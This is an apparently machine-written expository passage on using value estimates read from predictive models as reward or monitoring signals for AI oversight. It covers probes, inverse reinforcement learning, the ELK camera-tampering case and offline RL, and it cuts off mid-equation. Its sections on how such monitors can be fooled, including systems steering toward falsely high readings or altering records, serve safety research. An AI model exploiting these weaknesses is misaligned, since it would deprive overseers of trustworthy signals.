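# Reading out predicted values from pretrained models as an oversight signal

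## Using a predictor's estimate of value to supervise AI

A predictive model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in recorded data, such as the next move in a chess game, a driver's next action, or the next word of a text. In learning to predict what people will do, such a model may come to represent how well things are going for them. Some AI safety researchers hope to extract that estimate and use it for oversight, either as a reward for training another AI system or as a warning signal while a system is running. People cannot check everything that capable AI systems do, and a network that predicts people well may already have learned much of what an overseer would otherwise have to teach it.

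### A chess position as an example

A network trained only to predict the next move from a position in a chess game between club players may learn to track who is winning. It outputs only a probability for each legal move, and nobody trains it to evaluate positions. But club players who are a rook ahead tend to exchange pieces, and those who are a rook behind look for complications, so tracking who is winning would improve the network's predictions.

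A network trained to predict chess games can learn to estimate the players' strength. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a network trained to predict the next character in the written record of a game. A simple classifier used the network's internal state to sort players into those rated below 1550 and those rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. It performed much better than the same kind of classifier applied to a network with random weights. Strength is distinct from the state of the game, but both are hidden variables that help to predict moves.

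The terms for describing who is winning come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the total reward from a given point to the end. In chess, the return is the result of the game, which *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) scores as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The value of a situation, V(s), is the expected return from there if play continues under a stated policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a first and then following the policy. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) minus V(s), or how much better the action is than the policy's average.

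Suppose that a club player in some position chooses among three moves, with these invented numbers:

| Move | Probability that the player chooses it | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange queens | 0.6 | 0.70 | +0.11 |
| Push a pawn | 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.09 |
| Attack the king | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.39 |

The value of the position is the average of the action values, weighted by the probability of each action: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.59. The overseer wants this value, but the network outputs only the probabilities.

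That figure applies only to the club player's policy. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates positions assuming near-perfect play. As Narayanan and colleagues point out, a move that is best under that assumption can lead a human into a position too difficult to handle. A human player would therefore probably lose from some positions that Stockfish would win.

If the network holds an estimate of value, the estimate is in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a position. A readout is any procedure that turns activations or output probabilities into an estimate of value. The most common kind is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations: estimated value = w · h(s) + b, where h(s) is the list of activations for position s. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on positions with known labels, such as the eventual results, without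 changing the network. Some chess networks don't need a probe because their developers trained an extra output, called a value head, to predict the result, but a network that learned only to predict moves has no value head.

### Why overseers want such a signal

The readout could be used for reward modelling or monitoring. In reward modelling, engineers train a network to score an AI system's outputs as people would. They usually show raters two responses and fit scores r so that the probability of preferring response A to response B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), the Bradley–Terry formula. The scores represent what *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) calls an overall notion of "goodness", and reinforcement learning trains the AI system to produce high-scoring outputs. In monitoring, engineers compute the score while a deployed system runs, and a bad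 score can trigger a human review or halt an action without retraining the system.

Both uses need many reliable judgments, which people are slow to provide. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that labels are more expensive in fields such as medicine, where a single one may take expert knowledge and careful thought. Developers have tried replacing the raters with written principles or another language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that each substitute has its own drawback, because the outcome then depends on the developer's choice of principles or on what the labelling model learned in its own training.

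AI judges are also expensive at scale. *OSReward* (2026) tested them on the work of AI agents that operate computers. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7% on the hard cases, and one pass through the full test set cost about $100. The best judge costing under $3 reached 57.0%. Because a reinforcement learning run can require millions of verdicts, *OSReward* proposes a cheaper, purpose-built reward model.

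A readout takes little extra compute once it exists, since the network has to compute its activations anyway. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on the language model Gemma 3 12B to reward it for retracting or correcting its own false claims. Each rewarded correction cost roughly one ninetieth of what it would have cost with their reference grader, a larger model with web search. However, they had fitted the probes on that grader's verdicts, so the method still needed some expensive labels, though fewer. The probes also measured whether a correction was sound, which is narrower than whether things are going well.

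The more ambitious hope is to use a predictor to judge things that people can't label at all. An overseer may not understand an AI system's plan well enough to judge it. If a predictor already models both what people want and what the plan would do, its network may contain the judgment, and the overseer would only need to read it out.

### From "alignment by default" to finding goals in a world model

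John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gave an influential version of this hope. It starts with an extreme case, a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict their behaviour and would contain their values in the same sense that their bodies do. But nobody could use it to make those values the target of an AI system, because nobody could say which part of the simulation they were. Wentworth thinks it is harder to point to human values inside a model than to get a model to contain them.

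Real networks are far too small to simulate molecules, so they have to summarise. Wentworth calls a summary of a thing a natural abstraction if it keeps only the information relevant to things far away from it. "Tree" is an example, and networks trained without labels often have a single neuron or a direction in their activations that responds to trees. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a similarly simple embedding of human values. Wentworth later clarified that this estimate was about the things people care about, and expressed less confidence that "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction.

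One way to exploit such an embedding is to search the network for it with interpretability tools. Wentworth thought this plausible but warned that researchers do not know what type of object they are looking for and might fail to recognise it. The essay's main proposal is to train the network further on noisy data about what people want, hoping that it would use its existing model of human values to fit them. The data would have to be good enough to single out human values, yet too poor for the network to learn the quirks of the process that produced the labels. Wentworth gave this a 10–20% chance of working if the simple embedding exists, and noted that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. Multiplying this by the estimated chance that the embedding exists gives 7–14%, in line with the essay's overall figure of about 10% in the short term. The failure Wentworth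 most expected was a system selected for looking aligned.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studied the pointing problem for plain facts. Its example is an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences look good because a thief has tampered with the camera. The predictor must take the tampering into account to forecast the picture correctly, so in some sense it contains the fact the overseer lacks.

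The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an additional output that answers questions, on cases that people can judge with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit such data equally well. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal representation of events into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the overseer needs help. Any mistake by the human labellers makes the human simulator fit the data better than the direct translator.

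ARC's report "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is limited to narrow questions, whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. "How good are the consequences of this action?" is much too broad to qualify, so an appendix sketches how to build a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, without asking it. A person uses narrow answers to judge only what happens to them over the next day or so, and chooses which future version of themselves to trust with further decisions. That version chooses another, and so on, until a much later delegate rates the original action. The appendix presents this as an illustration, not a finished design.

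The researcher Sam Marks restated the ARC programme as a plan in three steps: extract a good predictor's information about what humans want, turn it into a utility function, and give that function to a reinforcement learning agent. The plan is attractive partly because it avoids the duplication in the usual approach, where a separately learned utility function and the agent's model of the world each contain a copy of human values. A predictor is also much easier to train than a utility function, because engineers can compare its forecasts with what happened, whereas nobody has a ready-made family of utility functions rich enough to include human values.

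Marks did not expect the plan to work. A method that retrieves a definite fact, such as whether someone has tampered with a sensor, may not help with "human values", which are complex and have no clear boundary. Results on narrow questions support only the claim that such methods can retrieve facts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* used models fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and linear probes usually recovered the right answer anyway. The plan also assumes that people have coherent values and that their behaviour reveals them, and Marks noted that either assumption could be false. Even with a correct utility function, the agent trained on it might learn to pursue something else.

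*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), written in a research programme under Wentworth's supervision, turned the plan into an architecture. Engineers first train a world model purely to predict observations. One procedure then locates the operator, the person whose goals are to count, and estimates that person's policy. Another infers a utility function from the policy, and a search procedure selects actions that the function scores highly. To infer the utility function, the proposal weighs every candidate U by

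weight(U) ∝ simplicity(U) / p(U),

where p(U) is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do better by U than the operator does. If one random policy in a thousand beats the operator at U, and one in ten beats the operator at an equally simple alternative, U receives a hundred times the weight. The operator need not be perfectly rational, only better than chance at getting what they want.

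The paper tries the calculation on a very small example and lists serious objections to it. The procedure might pick out chess programs, thermometers or evolution instead of the human, and the best-scoring utility function might be maximized by an outcome the operator would never endorse. The paper ends by treating two problems as central: identifying agents inside a neural network at all, and components of the system acquiring goals of their own.

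A more recent version of the idea does not search for an operator. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers have proved that the output scores of an ordinary next-word predictor already contain a reward function, provided that its training text consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. This condition matters because people often write and act in ways that are not near-optimal.

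### Three meanings of "predicted value"

These proposals speak of what people want, while the chess example concerned a player's chance of winning. "Predicted value" can refer to three quantities:

- what the modelled agent wants, meaning which outcomes it prefers;
- how likely the agent is to succeed, which depends also on its skill and its situation;
- what the overseer would approve of.

In chess, what the player values and what the overseer values are nearly the same, because every player wants to win and an overseer on the player's side wants that too. A readout that works in chess therefore gives little indication of which of the two it would follow elsewhere.

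Suppose instead that a model is trained to predict the emails and payments of a hospital's staff, and that the hospital's purchasing manager has been paying invoices from a shell company. The last and largest transfer needs one more signature.

| Situation | What the agent wants | Chance of success | What an informed overseer would approve of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager is one signature from the last transfer | The money, without discovery | High | Blocking the transfer |
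| An auditor has asked for the invoices | The money, without discovery | Low | Continuing the audit |
| A doctor at the same hospital treats a rare disease | The patient's recovery | Low | Continuing the treatment |

Suppose the readout tracks the chance of success with perfect accuracy. Used as a reward, it would train another system to complete frauds. Used as a monitor that raises an alarm when value drops, it would stay silent while a fraud was going well, but raise the alarm when an auditor arrived or when a doctor took on a difficult case.

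An overseer who sees only the forged invoices would approve of the transfer, and a readout trained on that overseer's verdicts could reproduce the mistake, as ARC's human simulator does. The chance of success is also ambiguous, because people act on what they believe. If the manager wrongly thinks the auditor has lost interest, a model that predicts the manager's behaviour may represent the manager's confidence rather than the real odds.

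Research on language models uses "value" in more than one sense. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, define it as the likelihood that a model's current strategy will achieve its goals. They trained models to prefer a particular word, and their measure of value rose when the model used the word but not when the word appeared in the user's prompt. They take this as a sign that the measure tracks the model's confidence in its own strategy rather than the desirability of the word. *BACH-V* (2026), by contrast, fits a separate linear probe for each of a set of human values in the ethical sense. A high reading means that a passage concerns that value, not that anyone is likely to succeed.

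### What a usable readout needs

The network must also represent the quantity the overseer has chosen to look for. Better prediction is a reason to expect this only if the quantity affects the recorded behaviour. For example, a club player's moves depend on who is winning, but they don't have to depend on what an outside overseer would think of the game.

The readout must also find that quantity and not something that merely correlates with it. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, had this problem with networks that had learned to play the video game Pong. They searched the activations, without labels, for a quantity with opposite signs from the two players' points of view, as value must have when one player's gain is the other's loss. In some layers the search instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching.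 Those features also switch between the players' viewpoints, so they met the same test. Labels do not remove the problem. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe fitted directly to final results can rely on fixed features of the question, such as how easy it looks, and so reveal little about whether the answer under way is good.

Finally, the readout must stay accurate in use. A chess program rewarded for raising it will steer towards positions that give high readings, including some where the readout may be wrong because club players never reach them and nobody fitted or tested the probe on them. In chess, an overseer can catch such errors by having club players finish the games and counting the results. The overseer may have no such check when an AI agent runs a project whose outcome arrives months later or whose records the agent can alter.

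## What training on behaviour reveals about value

Training on recorded behaviour only pushes a network to predict accurate probabilities for the next action. Whether it must estimate value to do this depends on how the agents in the data choose their actions. Theorists usually assume a simple rule under which any action is possible but better actions are more likely. If agents follow that rule, their behaviour reveals how much better one action is than another, but not how well they are doing overall.

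### Advantages without values

Suppose an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). The temperature τ sets how random the choices are. When τ is close to zero the agent nearly always takes the best action, and when τ is large it chooses almost at random. Because the probabilities must add up to 1,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Write V(s) for τ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ). Taking logarithms gives

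τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the advantage of the action. An observer who knows τ and the probabilities can therefore calculate every advantage but not V(s), because adding the same number to all the action values raises V(s) by that number without changing any probability.

This V(s) differs slightly from the ordinary expected return because it includes a bonus for randomness, which theorists add to make this kind of noisy choice optimal. The bonus depends only on τ and the probabilities, so it does not help determine the level.

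A network that predicts actions has the same freedom. Its last layer produces one score per action, called a logit, and the softmax formula above turns the logits into probabilities, normally with τ = 1. A network with logits of 2 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so does one with logits of 5 and 3. Reading the logits as action values gives V = log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13 for the first network and 5.13 for the second, yet both fit any record of behaviour equally well.

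The club player who exchanges queens with probability 0.6, pushes a pawn with probability 0.3 and attacks the king with probability 0.1 fits the rule closely if τ is 0.28. Subtracting 0.20 from all three action values doesn't change how often the player chooses each move, but it lowers the average value of the position from 0.59 to 0.39, from slightly ahead to clearly behind.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, when they fine-tuned language models by treating their logits as action values. They point out that the original logits only need to reflect the advantages correctly, while the value of each state "can be arbitrarily inaccurate".

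Recovering even the advantages from behaviour requires knowing the temperature τ. Doubling both τ and the differences between an agent's action values leaves its behaviour unchanged, so we cannot tell from behaviour how much an agent cares about its choices without knowing how carefully it chooses.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Over a sequence of decisions, each action value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s'), where s' is the next situation and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If chance affects what comes next, V(s') stands for an average. Putting this into the advantage formula gives

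r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s').

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that V can be any function here, and that each choice of V yields exactly one reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal. With n situations and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. Because the probabilities in each situation sum to 1, the policy gives only n × (k − 1) numbers, and the n missing ones are the values of the n situations.

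Suppose an employee finishes a report on 88% of evenings and goes home early on the rest. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, both of these invented explanations fit:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward for finishing | −0.13 | −4.13 |
| Value of the situation after finishing | 0 | 10 |
| Immediate reward for leaving early | −2.13 | 11.87 |
| Value of the situation after leaving early | 0 | −10 |
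| Action value of finishing | −0.13 | 4.87 |
| Action value of leaving early | −2.13 | 2.87 |

In the first explanation, the employee would rather finish than leave. In the second, the employee hates the work and does it for what comes later. The two action values differ by 2 in both cases, so the behaviour is the same.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described a way to change the reward without changing the best policy. The method, called potential-based shaping, takes any function Φ of the situation and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward when the system moves from s to s'. The additions cancel along any path except at its ends, so the best policy stays the same. Engineers use shaping to give a learning system more frequent feedback.

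An agent that makes no mistakes reveals even less than a noisy one, whose error rates at least show how much better some actions are than others. The error-free agent's behaviour shows only which action is best in each situation. A reward of zero everywhere would also explain that behaviour, because every action would then be optimal.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out the ambiguity that different kinds of data leave and identifies which uses it affects. A shaped reward still trains the right policy in the original environment, so an engineer who wants only that policy can ignore the ambiguity. But a monitor has to report how well things are going, and shaping directly changes the value it reports.

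The ambiguity also affects training when circumstances change. If leaving early no longer had later consequences, a system trained on the second explanation would leave almost every evening, but under the first explanation the employee would carry on as before.

### Watching agents in several environments

Such changes in circumstances can also help settle which explanation is right. Under the first explanation, a colleague with the same tastes who ignores the future entirely would finish the report on 88% of evenings. Under the second, the colleague would practically never finish it. More generally, Cao and colleagues proved that if two agents share a reward but differ enough in their discount factors or in what their actions lead to, their behaviour together determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*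 (2022) studies the same setting, with several experts who share a reward but face different environments.

The theorem requires that the agents share one reward and that the observer know each agent's discount factor and temperature. A predictive model's training data contains many people in many circumstances, but people who differ in circumstances usually differ in tastes as well. Cao and colleagues also warn that small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward if the environments are too similar.

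The result also assumes that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. If the reward can also depend on what happens next, adding the shaping terms of Ng, Harada and Russell leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. Changing the consequences of actions would then not reveal these terms, although changing the discount factor still could.

Another way to infer the reward is from how behaviour changes as a deadline approaches. If the final payoff is known and the reward for each action stays the same over time, these changes can reveal the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that this works only if, after some number of steps, the agent could be in any possible situation. Text cannot meet this condition if the situation is everything written so far, because after twenty words the situation can no longer be a ten-word passage.

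### Preferences and mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns preferences into actions. An observer using the softmax rule infers that the agent thinks its rarer actions are worse. Suppose a club player often overlooks a winning knight move, and so plays it only 2% of the time while playing a routine exchange 60% of the time. With τ = 0.28, the advantage formula puts the winning move 0.28 × log(0.60/0.02) = 0.95 below the exchange, which is nearly the whole difference between a win and a loss.

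In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any reward, some planner would turn it into exactly that behaviour.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that three absurd explanations do very well:

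- the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does;
- the agent is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite of everything it does;
- the agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the behaviour regardless of reward.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a program for the behaviour itself. Every explanation must at least reproduce the behaviour, so no other can be much shorter. The explanation people would accept as true must also record which actions are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. They argue for this rather than prove it, but the limit on how much shorter any explanation can be is enough to show that simplicity cannot reliably pick out the right one.

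More behavioural data would not help, because the absurd explanations fit all of it, so an observer has to add assumptions. *Finding Goals in the World Model* assumes that the operator does better than chance. This counts heavily against the anti-rational explanation, in which the operator's goal is the opposite of what they do, because nearly any random policy would achieve that goal better. The assumption does not exclude the perfectly rational explanation, because hardly any random policy is better than the operator at doing exactly what the operator does.

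Knowledge of particular biases helps more. An observer who knows that club players tend to overlook backward knight moves can stop treating the rarity of such a move as evidence that it is bad. Researchers can measure biases in chess because everyone knows the goal. They could use measurements from settings like this to correct for people's mistakes where the goal is unknown, but this assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in both.

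People infer each other's preferences all the time, which suggests that they share many of the assumptions needed to do so. A model trained on text may learn these assumptions too, because writers often describe actions as mistakes, temptations or sacrifices. Training on text may therefore teach a model more about preferences than training on records of actions alone. However, these descriptions are people's interpretations of behaviour, which can be wrong.

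### A reward inside a language model's logits

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to next-word prediction and obtained a reward they call endogenous. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next situation is that text plus the token. Their derivation does not discount later rewards.

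The analysis starts from an existing method that looks for the action values under which the recorded text is most likely, assuming that writers choose tokens by the softmax rule. Ordinary next-token training also maximises this likelihood, so a trained model's logits solve the problem. They are not the only solution, because adding the same number to all the logits that follow a given passage leaves the fit unchanged. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 3.

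Reading the logits as action values gives the reward for each token:

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s').

Adding up the rewards over a whole response cancels every V term except the first and last, because each of the others appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first is V(prompt), and Li and colleagues set the last to zero, so the total is V(prompt) plus τ times the log-probability of the whole response.

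A made-up three-token response, with τ = 1, shows the cancellation. The last column changes only the value after the first token, from 7 to 2.

| Token | Probability | V before | V after | Reward | Reward with 2 in place of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 4 | 7 | −3.69 | 1.31 |
| Second | 0.80 | 7 | 1 | 5.78 | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Whole response | 0.10 | | | 1.70 | 1.70 |

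The total is the same in both columns, but the first token looks harmful in one and helpful in the other. Next-token training doesn't determine which column is correct. An overseer can therefore use the endogenous reward to compare complete responses to the same prompt, but can't reliably judge from it whether a response is going well halfway through. The overseer also can't use it to compare responses to different prompts, because V(prompt) is just as arbitrary.

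In their experiments, Li and colleagues shrank the weights by 5% or 7% with each successive token, so the V terms no longer cancel. At the 5% rate, the two columns above would total 1.45 and 1.70. The benchmark results are therefore for a slightly different score from the one in the derivation, one that the arbitrary offsets can affect.

Li and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true reward, even with perfect knowledge of the writers' policy. Their guarantee concerns comparisons instead. Suppose the true reward and the endogenous reward each predict, by the Bradley–Terry formula, how often people prefer one response to another. Then the two predicted probabilities differ by at most

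τ × H × ε / 2,

where H is the number of tokens and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. For a response of 200 tokens with τ = 1, an error of 0.01 already makes the bound equal to 1, which says nothing, since two probabilities can never differ by more. To bring it down to 0.1, the model would have to estimate the probability of every token to within about 0.1%, including tokens it has rarely seen.

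The guarantee also assumes that the writers were soft-optimal, meaning they followed the softmax rule exactly, with action values that come from the true reward. Carefully chosen expert answers might come close, but ordinary web text comes from writers with different aims, some of whom want to mislead.

A second theorem gives upper limits on how far a model falls short of the expert, measured by the true reward. The limit grows with H² for the original model and with H for a model trained on the endogenous reward. Because these are only upper limits, they do not show that training helps in any given case. For a fixed prompt, the total score is the response's log-probability, so a system that maximises it learns to give the most likely response. If training includes the same bonus for randomness as the derivation, the original model is already optimal, so training does not change it.

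### Why common text scores highly

Li and colleagues note that responses frequent in the training data get a higher reward. This would make sense if writers were soft-optimal, because they would write good things more often than bad ones. If they are not, the reward measures popularity. Suppose 70% of the recorded answers to a question repeat a misconception and 10% are right. With τ = 1, the misconception scores log(0.7/0.1) = 1.95 higher than the right answer, and a model that predicts the data more accurately reproduces this gap more closely.

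A response's probability also depends on its wording and length. If a correct answer accounts for 60% of responses but has a hundred equally common phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of 0.6%. A stock phrase that makes up 2% of responses would be more probable than any of them. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1.

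Wulfmeier and colleagues tested how well such scores track quality on summaries, translations and school mathematics problems. Rewards from models with ordinary next-token training barely correlated with the usual measures of quality (−0.05 to 0.04), so they were practically useless. Li and colleagues report much better results on preference benchmarks, with different models and their weighted score. At the least, the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful reward from every next-token predictor.

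### Choosing the smallest reward

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) claim in *LC-ERD* that the ambiguity disappears in language models. They argue that the softmax must normalise the probabilities over a finite vocabulary at every step, and that this fixes the free function V. They say the result is the unique "minimal-norm reward" that fits the data, meaning the one whose entries are smallest overall.

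The first part of the argument fails because normalisation removes any constant added to all the logits, which leaves their level free. For example, logits of 2 and 0 produce the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 3, and in both cases the probabilities add up to 1. Although a particular network's logits determine a particular V, the training data does not determine those logits.

Imposing a separate minimal-norm condition can pick out a single reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose, from all the rewards that fit an expert's policy, the one with the smallest average square over the expert's behaviour, and prove that it is unique. They describe it as a representative of the compatible rewards and say explicitly that choosing it does not remove the ambiguity. Their error bounds concern how quickly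 an estimate approaches this representative, which may be far from the true reward.

This choice discards the overall level of reward, which is what an overseer wants to know. Adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so the reward with the smallest average square must average exactly zero over the expert's behaviour. For example, suppose one agent chooses every day between rewards of 2 and 0, and another chooses between 5 and 3. With τ = 1 they behave identically, and the rule assigns both agents rewards of 0.24 and −1.76. The second agent gains 3 more every day, but the assigned rewards average zero for both.

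The method in *LC-ERD* does not depend on the claim, because the V terms cancel when Chen and colleagues add their correction to the endogenous reward. The final formula contains only log-probabilities and a measure of disagreement between two policies. The method also keeps only sampled solutions whose final answers pass a check, which adds information about success that the logits alone do not supply. Chen and colleagues say that the uncorrected reward mainly measures how likely a text is, not whether its reasoning is sound.

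Wulfmeier and colleagues used a related rule during training, adding a penalty on (V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s'))², the square of the reward implied by the model's values and probabilities. The penalty ties the values of successive situations together and favours small rewards. In a version that also trained on some of the model's own outputs, the correlations with quality rose to between 0.17 and 0.65. The penalty cannot explain all of the improvement, because they found that these outputs, which supplied examples of worse work to contrast with the demonstrations, were important for consistent results.

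### When prediction does depend on value

Real records contain more than choices between actions by softmax agents. In some of them the level of value affects what happens next.

One such case is the club players' tendency to exchange pieces when ahead. Suppose they exchange 60% of the time when ahead and 40% when behind, and are ahead as often as behind. Knowing who is ahead then reduces a predictor's uncertainty by 0.03 bits per decision, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the rates were 90% and 10%, the reduction would be 0.53 bits. A large network trained on millions of games can pick up even a small gain. But it may not need the true value, because counting the pieces could provide most of the benefit. A readout would then find the piece count and miss a positional advantage.

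Resignation gives a firmer hold on the level. It always leads to a loss, so its action value is 0, and the advantage formula becomes

V(s) = −τ log π(resign|s).

For a softmax player with τ = 0.1, a resignation probability of 14% implies a value of 0.20, and one of 0.3% implies 0.58. Any other action with a known return, such as accepting a draw, can be used in the same way. The method is best at detecting low values. When a player is doing well, resignations are so rare that the data barely determines their probability, so it is hard to tell a small lead from a large one. Real players also resign for other reasons, such as politeness or lack of time.

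Recorded results provide the most direct evidence. If a game record ends with the result, a network trained on it has to predict who won from the moves. When a game ends by resignation, there is no checkmate to show who won, so the network has to evaluate the final position. If the record lists the result before the moves, as many chess files do, the network learns how winners and losers play differently. An overseer can then use Bayes' rule to convert the probabilities of the moves into a probability of winning. Suppose wins and losses are equally likely at first, and each of a player's ten moves is 1.1 times as probable in a game marked as a win as in one marked as a loss. The odds of a win are then 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%.

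When the rules and the reward are known, an overseer can estimate value even if the network doesn't represent it internally. The predictor plays out the game many times from the current position, choosing moves for both sides, and the average result estimates the position's value for the recorded players. If draws are ignored, a hundred playouts from a position worth 0.59 typically give an estimate off by about 0.05. This is far slower than reading activations. Outside games, the predictor would also have to forecast how the world responds to each action, and someone would have to judge whether the outcome was a success.

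All these results concern the players' chance of success, whereas written verdicts such as reviews, grades and corrections are evidence about approval. To predict the verdict that follows a piece of work, a language model has to estimate what the reviewer would think of it. One common method asks a model whether an answer is correct and uses the log-probability of "Yes" as the score. Li and colleagues show that this method is a special case of their reward. The arbitrary offsets cause no problem here as long as the overseer uses the probability itself. But like ARC's human simulator, the score can reproduce the mistakes of the people who judged similar answers in the training data.

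## Whose value a predictor estimates: lessons from offline reinforcement learning

A network trained on records that include results can learn to predict those results, and such a prediction is an estimate of value. Value always depends on the policy being followed, which here is the policy of the people who produced the records. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn policies and value functions from recorded data without trying out new actions, call this the behaviour policy. An overseer usually wants to know how well things are going for a different agent, whose chances may be much better or worse.

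### The value of the behaviour policy

Suppose White can win a chess position only by finding five difficult moves in a row, and loses after any mistake. With perfect play the position is worth 1. A club player who finds each move 60% of the time wins 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and a master who finds each move 95% of the time wins 77% of the time. If club players produced 90% of the recorded games from this position and masters the rest, a network that sees only the position should predict 0.15. That matches the average result of the recorded games, but it is too high for a club player and too low for a master or a strong chess program.

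An overseer who used this estimate to monitor the program would get an alarm whenever the program reached the winning position. Training the program with the estimate as its reward would teach it to avoid that position. Recording more games from the same players would not help, because the estimate would just converge to 0.15.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) showed a similar gap in a small simulated maze. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, and a quarter of the time the agent landed in a random place instead of the intended one. The data contained one optimal run and 99 runs of random moves. Random movers take a long time to reach the goal, so the behaviour policy's value fell much faster with distance from the goal than the optimal value did. Far from the goal, the differences in value were so small that noise obscured them,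 and a policy that followed the estimates did badly.

The same records can yield either kind of value, depending on the training target. Temporal-difference learning repeatedly moves each estimate Q(s,a) towards the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what follows. Using the action a' that the recorded agent took next gives the behaviour policy's value:

target = r + γQ(s',a').

Using the best available action instead gives the optimal value:

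target = r + γ max Q(s',b), over all actions b.

A network that only predicts records has no direct reason to calculate the maximum, since the recorded agents often did something else.

The behaviour policy's value can still help to improve that policy. If the club player who usually exchanges queens always did so in that position, the position's value would rise from 0.59 to 0.70, even if the player then carried on as before. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested one such step of improvement, with a constraint that kept the new policy close to the data. The single step beat the published results of repeated-improvement methods on a large part of D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data, mostly from simulated robots. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that estimating the value of a policy other than the one in the data is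 noisy, and that repeated improvement magnifies the noise.

### Confounding

Even as a guide to the recorded players, the results that follow a move can mislead about what the move achieves. Suppose the records contain these invented games:

| | Wins by masters | Wins by novices | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |
| Quiet move | 9 of 10 (90%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

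A predictor given only the move should estimate a 74% chance of winning for the sacrifice, but a novice who copies it wins 20% of the time. The predictor also ranks the moves incorrectly. It rates the sacrifice twice as high as the quiet move, although masters and novices both do better with the quiet move. Skill is a confounder here, a hidden cause of both the choice of move and the result. The sacrifice gets a high estimate mostly because the players who choose it are usually masters.

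In symbols, the predictor calculates

P(win | move) = Σ P(win | move, skill) × P(skill | move),

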